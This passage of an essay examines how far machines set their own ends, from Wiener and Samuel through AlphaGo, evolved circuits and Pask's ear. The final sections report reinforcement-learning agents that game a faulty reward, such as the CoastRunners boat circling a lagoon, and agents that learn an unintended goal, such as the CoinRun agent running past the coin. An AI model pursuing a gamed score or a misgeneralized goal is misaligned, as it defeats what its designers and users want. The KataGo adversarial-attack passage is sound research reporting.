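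Most of the danger Wiener described comes from speed. People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want.

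None of these machines needs a will of its own. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked for. Wiener goes further when he compares intelligent machines with slaves, such as the clever Greek who managed his Roman master, and says that nobody can have both complete intelligence and complete subservience. Unlike that slave, who was a person with purposes before he was enslaved, the checkers program had only the purpose that Samuel gave it.

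Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He says that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

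Wiener and Samuel each conceded more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wiener granted that people may, in principle, be able to understand every machine they make "sooner or later", and that a checkers program could consider only a fixed list of factors. His claim was about how long understanding takes. Samuel allowed for subsidiary intentions, and his program derived one that contradicted its starting instructions when it reversed the sign of a feature. He could fairly call the new aim his own, since it followed from his goal and his learning rule. But then "put in" covers weights he would have rejected as well as those he chose, in the same broad sense that a teacher has put in everything a pupil ever works out.

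Samuel also leaves out a possibility when he offers a choice between magic and an illusory will. If Boden is right that a mechanical account of autonomy does not explain it away, people may be mechanical in some sense and still have wills. A machine without a will would then lack something that engineers could at least try to describe. Samuel was entitled to say that his own program had no will, but a checkers program cannot settle whether every future machine must lack one.

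Samuel kept disagreeing with Wiener about the danger of machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Looking back after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) described the later fears as "largely unjustified". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lies in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and does not come from an independent will. The bottle factory is an example of that danger. Wiener told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men thought that the machines of their time got their purposes from people. Samuel found this reassuring, but Wiener did not, because people often state their purposes badly and notice late. Samuel's argument about the will does not address that problem.

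### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Samuel's method was hard to transfer to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found features whose weighted sum reliably separated good positions from bad ones. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, overcame these difficulties with neural networks, programs whose internal connections adjust during training. Silver, Huang and colleagues described the system, AlphaGo, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016).

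AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the next move, using 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It was right 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They trained a second network on a large collection of self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

The search combined the two. For each possible move it kept an average value, Q, of the positions that the move had led to so far. It always explored next the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus:

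bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the first network gave to the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The bonus steers the search towards moves that a strong human would consider, and each move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it.

The search can still try an unlikely move. Suppose c = 5 and N = 10,000, so √N is 100. A popular move with P = 0.4 that the search has already tried 8,000 times has a bonus of about 0.025. A move with P = 0.0001 that it has never tried has a bonus of 0.05. If the two values of Q are about equal, the search tries the unlikely move. If the positions that follow look good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to that move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

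Samuel would have recognised nearly all of AlphaGo's methods, including look-ahead, learned scoring and improvement through self-play. But he had not managed to let his own program form its own measures of a good position. AlphaGo's programmers still gave it some hand-made inputs, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones, but they did not tell it which patterns were strong.

### Move 37

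In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this move, called a shoulder hit, nearer the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much secure territory along the edge. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee left the table and spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous autumn, said it was not a human move, then called it beautiful. The stone later worked well with others across the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

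Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-10,000 chance of a human playing the move. The figure came from the program's own model of human play rather than a survey of experts, but it does show that AlphaGo did not get the move by imitation. The part of the system that had learned from human games gave the move a low probability, and the search and the position values outweighed it.

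In the fourth game, Lee was losing when he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78. AlphaGo's model also put the probability of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo then played badly and lost. Because Lee found the move despite its low probability, the figure can show that a move is unusual for people but not that it is beyond them.

### Whether the move was already in the rules

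One could argue that nobody, human or machine, created move 37. Under rules that forbid endless repetition, Go has finitely many possible games, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, whether or not anyone knows it. The move's merit would then have been implied by the rules for as long as they had existed, as a theorem is implied by its axioms. Schaeffer and colleagues established one such result for checkers, announcing in 2007, after many years of computing, that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

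But AlphaGo only estimated, from a sample of continuations, that the move gave it good chances. Nobody has proved that it was the best move on the board, so AlphaGo was more like a mathematician backing a conjecture than one proving a theorem. And if finding a move deserves no credit because the move was already implicit in the rules, then Lee deserves none for move 78, and no mathematician deserves any for a theorem. Accepting this means denying discovery to people as well as machines.

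A more useful version of this view places the latent property in AlphaGo. Its networks did not change during the match, so anyone who had set up the same position on a copy the day before, with the same thinking time, would probably have seen the same move. In this respect, move 37 was like the governor's hunting.

AlphaGo's surprising moves differ from an engine's hunting in two ways. Maxwell's condition predicts hunting without a trial run, but the only practical way to learn what AlphaGo would play was to let it search. Hunting was also a by-product that served no purpose, whereas AlphaGo was disposed to play such moves because training had strengthened whatever tended to win games. The word "latent" covers both accidents of construction and properties that a process has selected because they serve an end.

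A modest form of the other reading, that finding the move was the machine's own achievement, is therefore fairly easy to defend. No person supplied the move, and nobody on DeepMind's team could have, since none of them played at Lee's level. The system also wasn't lucky in the way Aristotle's collector of subscriptions was. If Lee had placed his stones elsewhere, the search would have led to a different move with the same aim, and the system won too many games for chance to explain.

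AlphaGo had studied human games, but a program can surpass it without them. In 2017 DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random play and saw no human games. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. The designers still deserve a great deal of credit, as a champion's coach does, for the learning method and the enormous amount of practice they arranged, but that is compatible with the program having found the move.

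The modest form stops at the end that the move served. DeepMind defined success as winning, and a win by half a point counted for as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo often gave up territory when it was ahead, because a safe narrow win was worth more to it than a large risky one. Its training could make it better at winning, but nothing in the system could have led it to care about winning handsomely, or to prefer a close game to an easy one. This is the life-plan that Wheeler finds missing from ordinary accounts of autonomy. Of the five questions, only the one about what found the means gets a clearly different answer for AlphaGo than for the governor. (Training can also leave a system pursuing an end that nobody set, as in the case of a racing boat discussed later.)

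The process that produced move 37 can also produce hidden weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level. One of its methods was to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then surround KataGo's encircling stones, a danger KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. The attacker was otherwise poor at Go and lost to amateurs, but a good human player could learn the method and use it without a computer. KataGo's designers did not intend this weakness, just as DeepMind did not intend move 37. Training favoured moves like move 37 because they won games, but it left KataGo's weakness in place because self-play rarely exploited it.

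### Chess concepts and a problem of Erdős

If a program has found a new way to win, people might be able to learn it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules alone. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

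They then took chess positions that illustrated these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player chose moves in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players are very few, and practice with unusual puzzles may account for part of the improvement. The players also saw only AlphaZero's moves and calculations, because nobody could give them the concepts in words. Still, people seem able to learn some of what AlphaZero had found and use it in games without a computer's help. Lovelace had expected people to gain new insight into a subject by preparing problems for the engine, whereas these players gained it by studying what the machine had worked out.

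In mathematics the comparison with theorems and axioms becomes literal. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, which a public website now collects. Number 728 is about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n! exactly. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! only has to divide n! times the factorial of the excess. For example, with a = 3, b = 5 and n = 6, the excess is 2, and 3! × 5! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. With a = 4, b = 6 and n = 8, the excess is again 2, but the division leaves a remainder.

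In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, together proved that the excess can be about as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both sizeable fractions of n. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nat Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The proof turns the question into one about binomial coefficients, then counts the carries when adding a number to itself in different bases. For most numbers there are enough carries to make the division work.

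The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the systems had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he and others could tell, the result was not in the existing literature, although they found similar results with similar proofs. The result was therefore new but not radically so, as is true of much good human mathematics. It followed from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted, but nobody said this meant it had already been found.

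People had set the goal, and in this case they had to correct it before the problem was worth giving to a machine. Erdős and his co-authors had worded the question loosely enough to allow trivial answers, so users of the website had to work out what the authors must have meant.

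## Evolved circuits and Pask's ear: physical properties nobody had examined

The rules of Go define everything that can matter in a game, so a program given the rules and the state of play has all the information it needs. A circuit, however, is a physical object with properties its diagram leaves out. Its wires store a little charge, its parts warm up, and neighbouring parts disturb each other. Engineers normally keep these effects too small to matter. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex let an evolutionary search build circuits using any physical behaviour of the hardware, including these effects.

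### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an experiment with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. The chip had 4,096 small cells in a square grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule and pass on the result. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits of memory set the wiring and rules of all 100 cells. No setting could damage the chip, so it was safe to try bits at random.

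The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousand microseconds.

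The search went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each kind in random order, and scored the output.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It filled the other 49 places with offspring of the present generation. The best string could expect twice as many offspring as one in the middle of the ranking. Most offspring combined parts of two parents, and each had two or three random changes on average.
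5. It returned to step 2 with the new generation.

The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during the 1 kHz tones and its average during the 10 kHz tones. In idealised form, the best circuits at four points in the experiment behaved like this:

| Generation | Behaviour | Average at 1 kHz | Average at 10 kHz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stuck at 5 volts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
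| 220 | copies the tone to the output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,100 | steady for 1 kHz, copies 10 kHz | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3,500 | steady for both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Thompson had to adjust this score by hand. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, and the search failed. He concluded that the score must reward very small improvements. He also found that slight measuring errors gave some credit to circuits that merely copied their input, and the search got stuck on them until he adjusted the scale so that they scored zero.

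The computer ran the search for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. It made 250,000 tests, although there are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings. Around generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below about 1.6 kHz, so it was not limited to two tones.

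### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He first removed from the diagram every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half. Next he had a program hold randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1, and leave each one that way if the circuit still performed as well. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit perform worse.

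Some of these 32 cells had no wired path by which they could affect the output. Most of those had only a small influence, such as a slight delay when the tone changed, but the circuit performed much worse when Thompson held part of one cell fixed. That part's own output was not connected to anything, although other signals passed through the cell. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, and did not establish which.

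In Ronald and Sipper's test for emergence, the design language for an FPGA is logic gates and wires. In that language, holding a cell at a fixed value should make no difference if its output goes nowhere, but in the laboratory it made a large difference. Nobody could have explained the circuit by studying its diagram longer, because the diagram left out part of the cause. Karl Sims's pictures were also hard to explain, but the code contained everything that produced them.

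Engineers leave these effects out because, as Thompson explains, a person designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it interacts. Designers therefore divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, so they can understand each part separately. A search that only tests finished circuits can do without these restrictions, because it works without anyone understanding the parts.

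The disadvantage is that the circuit depended on conditions nobody had specified. During the search the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the circuit began to make mistakes. When he loaded the best string into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature, but warned that this might not work.

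According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolved hardware has not found mainstream use. But engineers now routinely use the tiny differences between nominally identical chips, which Thompson's circuit used by accident, to give each chip its own identity.

### The evolved radio

A few years later Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. He built a board on which about 1,500 electronic switches could connect ten transistors in different ways, and set a target of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which he left out. Jon Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score for any output above 60 Hz, which was in essence

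score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 measurements, and k is a constant. A perfectly steady 20 kHz signal would score 80 per cent of the second term's maximum. The first term rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had added it because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, and in preliminary trials without it the search never started.

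Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Layzell wanted oscillators, but his score did not fully test for them, and some other circuits scored well although an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency kept changing. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The 20 measurements took only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. The metal tracks printed on the board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a radio input needs. Many of these circuits also reacted when somebody brought a hand near them.

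Even the successful oscillators depended on things outside the design. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Whether the iron was on or off, they started again if the computer reset the switches, but not if it set them in a different order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Layzell also simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real one, and the simulation did not oscillate.

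### What selection adds

Stray coupling between cells and the board's ability to act as an aerial were latent properties of the hardware before anyone ran a search. They are clearer examples than the governor's hunting, which Maxwell could derive from masses, friction and linkages that engineers already knew about. Even complete drawings of Layzell's board would not have shown an engineer the computers across the room.

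But the tone detector did not exist until the search assembled it. A chip straight from the factory has stray coupling but cannot tell one tone from another. The chip's unexamined properties do not fully explain why the coupling between these particular cells helps to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz, since a great many of those properties played no part. The explanation also has to include how the computer scored thousands of slightly different circuits on the test and kept those in which the coupling happened to help.

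Selection depends only on how well a circuit performs, so any physical effect that changes the score can end up in the design, including effects nobody knows about. Bird and Layzell compare this with the bones of the mammalian middle ear. One of them descends from a fish bone that was once part of the gills and later propped the jaw. That bone could already transmit vibrations, but its descendants came to be used for hearing only much later.

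This makes the experiments cases of directed development, since the circuits changed from one generation to the next in a way that served an end. But the direction came from the search, not from the finished circuit. When Thompson's chip got too hot, the circuit did nothing to compensate. When he moved the circuit to a new corner of the chip, it recovered only because the computer resumed testing and varying it. "The system" therefore counts as adjusting to changed circumstances only if it includes the computer, in which case it also includes the scoring rule that Thompson wrote.

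According to Discover magazine, Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey thought that nobody can analyse how evolved robots work, and that people will therefore find it much easier to attribute consciousness to a robot. Thompson disagreed. Harvey may be right about how people would react, but the difficulty of analysing a robot is no evidence of whether it is conscious. The difficulty is also a matter of degree, since Thompson isolated the 32 cells that mattered, though he could not say exactly how they worked.

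### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell regarded the radio as only the second device to build its own sensor in this way. The first, in their view, was a 1950s device by Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who also built teaching machines and a light show that responded to music.

Bird and Ezequiel Di Paolo describe the apparatus in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so more current flows along it and it keeps growing, while a thread that carries no current dissolves again. Because the total current was limited, a thread that carried more of it left less for the others. If Pask left a network of threads in place for a long time and then changed the pattern of current, a new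 network began to form, but the old one tended to grow back when he restored the original pattern.

Pask connected electrodes to a device that displayed the dish's electrical response. When he liked the response, he supplied more current, which let the threads grow more, but he did not specify where they should grow. The liquid was also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetism and chemical changes, so any of these could affect which threads survived. In a paper for a 1958 symposium, he reported a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, after more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. The training took about half a day. He also reported growing one network that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

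The evidence for all this is thin. Besides Pask's own account, there is a 2001 memoir by his friend Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician. Beer recalled a night in 1956 or 1957 when the two men cut pieces out of the threads, watched the gaps close, and wondered whether the dish could adapt to something stranger, such as sound. By dawn they had lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the traffic on Baker Street, and Pask, watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear." Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded it. Bird and Di Paolo admire Pask, but say they lack clear information about the experimental details and know of no independent replication. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, includes photographs of a copper thread growing in a similar way, which make the growth credible but do not test whether the threads could respond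 to sound.

It is also unclear what the microphone did. As Beer remembered it, Pask's idea was that sound waves could act on the liquid itself, which would have made the threads part of the sense organ. If the microphone instead fed an electrical signal into the dish, it detected the sound and the threads only had to respond to a varying current. Beer's recollection does not settle which happened, so Pask's ear is better evidence that threads might help sense sound than that they did.

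### Cariani and epistemic autonomy

Much of the ear's reputation comes from Peter Cariani, a hearing researcher who used it to make a philosophical argument. Cariani (1998) begins by dividing any animal or robot into parts that sense, parts that act, and parts that coordinate the two. Most learning machines change only the coordinating parts. Like Boden, he thinks a machine gains some autonomy when its behaviour comes to depend on its own past, but he points out that its designer has still decided what it can perceive.

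That limits what the machine can learn. If two objects give the same sensor readings, any program that works only from those readings must treat them alike. If the litter robot's only sensor is a camera, for instance, the robot cannot learn to tell an empty can from a full one that looks the same, however long it practises. In such a case, Cariani says, a person has to notice that the readings are inadequate and supply better ones.

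A machine that could build new sensors would not have to wait for that person. By changing what it can sense, it would determine which features of the world it can use as information. Cariani calls this a degree of "epistemic autonomy" relative to the designer. He describes other ways to gain some of this autonomy. A person with a Geiger counter can hear radiation through ears that evolved for other purposes, and a small child pokes things to see how they move. The litter robot could nudge the can and watch how far it slid, getting a new kind of reading from its old camera.

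Bird, Layzell and colleagues use an alphabet to explain the contrast. A machine that learns by recombining the inputs it was given can form new words, while one that builds a sensor adds a letter. In one of their examples, a small research robot learned to recognise from an object's size whether the object would be too heavy to lift. This was a useful new word, but the robot's makers had supplied all the letters. In these terms, Samuel's checkers program formed new words from the 38 features he had listed. AlphaGo developed its own measures of a good position, but it also used only descriptions of the board that its programmers had chosen.

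Devices that build their own sensors have remained rare. In 1998 Cariani described Pask's devices as apparently the only artefacts that had found for themselves which features of the world were relevant to a task. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, noted that simulated organisms cannot evolve ways of interacting with their surroundings that the model's designer did not provide, and discussed a model meant to overcome this limit. *Metasensor* (2024) reports that research on evolving robots' sensors still often consists of choosing a combination of sensors from the designer's library.

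Bird and Layzell think it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sense, because a programmer who simulates a sensor must state beforehand which stimuli affect it and how. They argue that a device can evolve a new sense only if it is in the physical world, is made of parts with no fixed function, and responds to many kinds of influence. Bird, Layzell and colleagues are more cautious and say it is undecided whether pure computation could produce new primitives, their term for the letters of the alphabet. If the stricter view is right, a dish of iron threads could have more epistemic autonomy than AlphaGo, but that would not make it more intelligent or more autonomous in general.

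### Who chose the reward

One objection is that Pask, not the dish, decided what counted as information. He wanted a response to sound, so he increased the current when the dish gave one. Another dish became sensitive to magnetism because he rewarded that. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) argues that people should get to know self-organising networks by interacting with them, and compares this with training an elephant to stand on its hind legs. The comparison supports the objection, because the trainer controls the reward.

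Cariani has a good reply, because he separates a system's goals from its senses. A reward can require a machine to tell two things apart without specifying which physical difference to use. Pask chose the two tones, but he did not choose an arrangement of threads that would respond to them differently, and he probably could not have described one. Similarly, bats did not choose the standard of survival and reproduction by which their ancestors acquired echolocation, but echolocation still gives them information that human senses do not provide.

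The reply supports a narrower claim than "autonomy" suggests. A machine may find its own way of knowing about the world, but the end that this knowledge serves can still come entirely from somebody else. Of the five questions, the reply bears on what found the means, but not on who set the end or whether the system can revise it.

Even the narrower claim lacks a fully convincing example. If the reports are accurate, the ear distinguished one stimulus from another, but a person had picked the kind of stimulus. Nobody had picked radio waves for the radio to respond to, and Layzell would have preferred a circuit that ignored them. Yet the radio did not use the signal from nearby computers to detect or distinguish anything. It passed the signal on because a strong, steady output earned a high score. Thompson's circuit did distinguish two tones, and the experiment is well documented, but he supplied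 the wire that brought them in.

A defender of the ear could add that current was a special kind of reward, because Pask's threads dissolved without it, whereas Samuel's program would have kept running whatever its score. This makes the dish a little like the self-maintaining bacterium in Formosa and colleagues' account of agency. On this view, the threads already stood to gain from current because of their physics, and Pask only made it conditional, as the trainer does with a bun.

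Unlike the dish, an elephant wants food before the trainer arrives, looks for it elsewhere if the trainer leaves, and may ignore the bun when it is full. The threads in the dish grew where current flowed and dissolved where it did not. A candle flame depends on wax in much the same way, and even spreads towards fresh fuel, but people can explain everything it does without supposing it is trying to stay alight.

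## The racing boat and the coin: learned behaviour aimed at the wrong end

Pask watched his dish and gave it more current when he liked its response. In reinforcement learning, a computer gives the rewards according to a rule that someone wrote beforehand. The rule may reward something its author did not want. A system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct rule, and then it is harder to say where the system's aim came from. Researchers have produced both failures in simple video games, the first with a racing boat and the second with a coin.

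### How a reward shapes behaviour

A reinforcement-learning system, which researchers call an agent, acts repeatedly in an environment. In a video game, it receives the screen image, chooses a button, and then receives a new image and a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. At first its choices are close to random. After each batch of play, a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected and less likely if they earned less. AlphaGo improved this way by playing against earlier versions of itself.

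Many systems pair an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. Suppose the critic predicts 6 points from a ledge, and the agent jumps and goes on to earn 10. That is 4 more than predicted, so the algorithm makes jumping from that ledge more likely and raises the prediction towards 10.

The reward therefore works only by changing the network. The agent may contain nothing that corresponds to the rule behind the reward, just as a dog that sits for biscuits may know nothing of its owner's reasons. When training ends, the rule no longer has any influence, and the agent keeps doing whatever training made likely.

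### The boat that went in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for finishing, though most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing, so they included the game in a racing benchmark.

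The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps toward a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 100 points and that a race takes two minutes and passes 30 targets. A boat that races scores 3,000 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three targets, a boat that circles for two minutes scores 3,600.

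Shaping avoids this problem if it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position on the course a value, and the agent's reward for each move is the change in value. A boat that goes from a position worth 40 to one worth 70 gains 30 points, and loses them if it goes back. Since a full circle returns the boat to where it started, the rewards along the way add up to zero.

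The trouble with CoastRunners was a latent property of the game. The targets' positions and the time they took to reappear were set before any agent played, and a person with a map and a stopwatch could have worked out that circling scored more points. In training, the agent found this means of getting a high score by trial and error. People had chosen the score as the end, and they had chosen badly. Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by making as many bottles as it can, fails in the same way.

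OpenAI's proposed remedies would all change what the agent learns from. It could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could judge some of its runs, and a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer the usual goal of a racing game. Clark and Amodei saw that this last method could also fail. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is never serious, even where the stakes are much higher.

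### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, an even simpler game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character takes it or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

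In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 of these levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always stood beside the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

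Nothing was wrong with the reward, since people wanted the agent to get the coin and the game paid it for getting the coin. But in training, an agent that simply ran to the right would have earned exactly as much. For a character that survives the obstacles, the points are:

| What the agent has learned to do | Coin at the far right | Coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
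| Run to the far right | 10 | 0, unless the coin is in its path |

The two columns differ only once the coin moves. More training on the original levels could have made the agent faster or safer, but the reward did not train it to prefer the coin. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on what was easier for its network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or are rewarded more often. They compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

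The mistake would have been hard to see from the success rate alone. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a character running through a level often touches the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. After running past the coin, it could end up jumping against the right-hand wall for ever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

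Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead. They compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall. Then they made the wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before it, so the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

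### A wrong reward and a wrong learned end

The agents' scores help distinguish the two failures. Both agents did something nobody intended, but the boat scored very well, while the CoinRun agent scored badly on the same reward that had trained it. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an end other than the intended one, rather than simply becoming incompetent.

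The two problems also need different repairs. More training on the same score would only make the boat better at circling, so somebody has to change the score. The CoinRun reward can stay the same if the training levels become more varied. When 2 per cent of them had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much better at going to the coin in the test. Another group repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

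This was easy because the researchers knew what to vary. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

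Sometimes the designers may not have settled on a goal. The same researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals.

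### A strategy as a latent property

The CoinRun agent's network, like AlphaGo's, did not change during the test, so the agent was already disposed to run past a displaced coin before anyone moved one. Nobody could have discovered this disposition from the agent's score or by watching it play the original levels, because an agent that was pursuing the coin would have done much the same. The disposition was a latent property in the same sense as a governor's tendency to hunt.

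Unlike hunting, though, this disposition organised the agent's other skills. In levels it had never seen, the agent jumped and dodged at different places and still arrived at the far right. The disposition explains which way it went at each point and why it left behind a coin worth 10 points. One can therefore argue that a strategy can itself be a latent property, because the learned goal was in the trained system, unnoticed, and directed what the system did.

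If that is right, a behaviour can come from a latent property and still follow a strategy, because "latent" describes what people knew about the system and "strategy" describes how its behaviour is organised. Finding the cause of a strange behaviour in the network's connections does not show that the behaviour had no aim, since a learned aim would also be in those connections.

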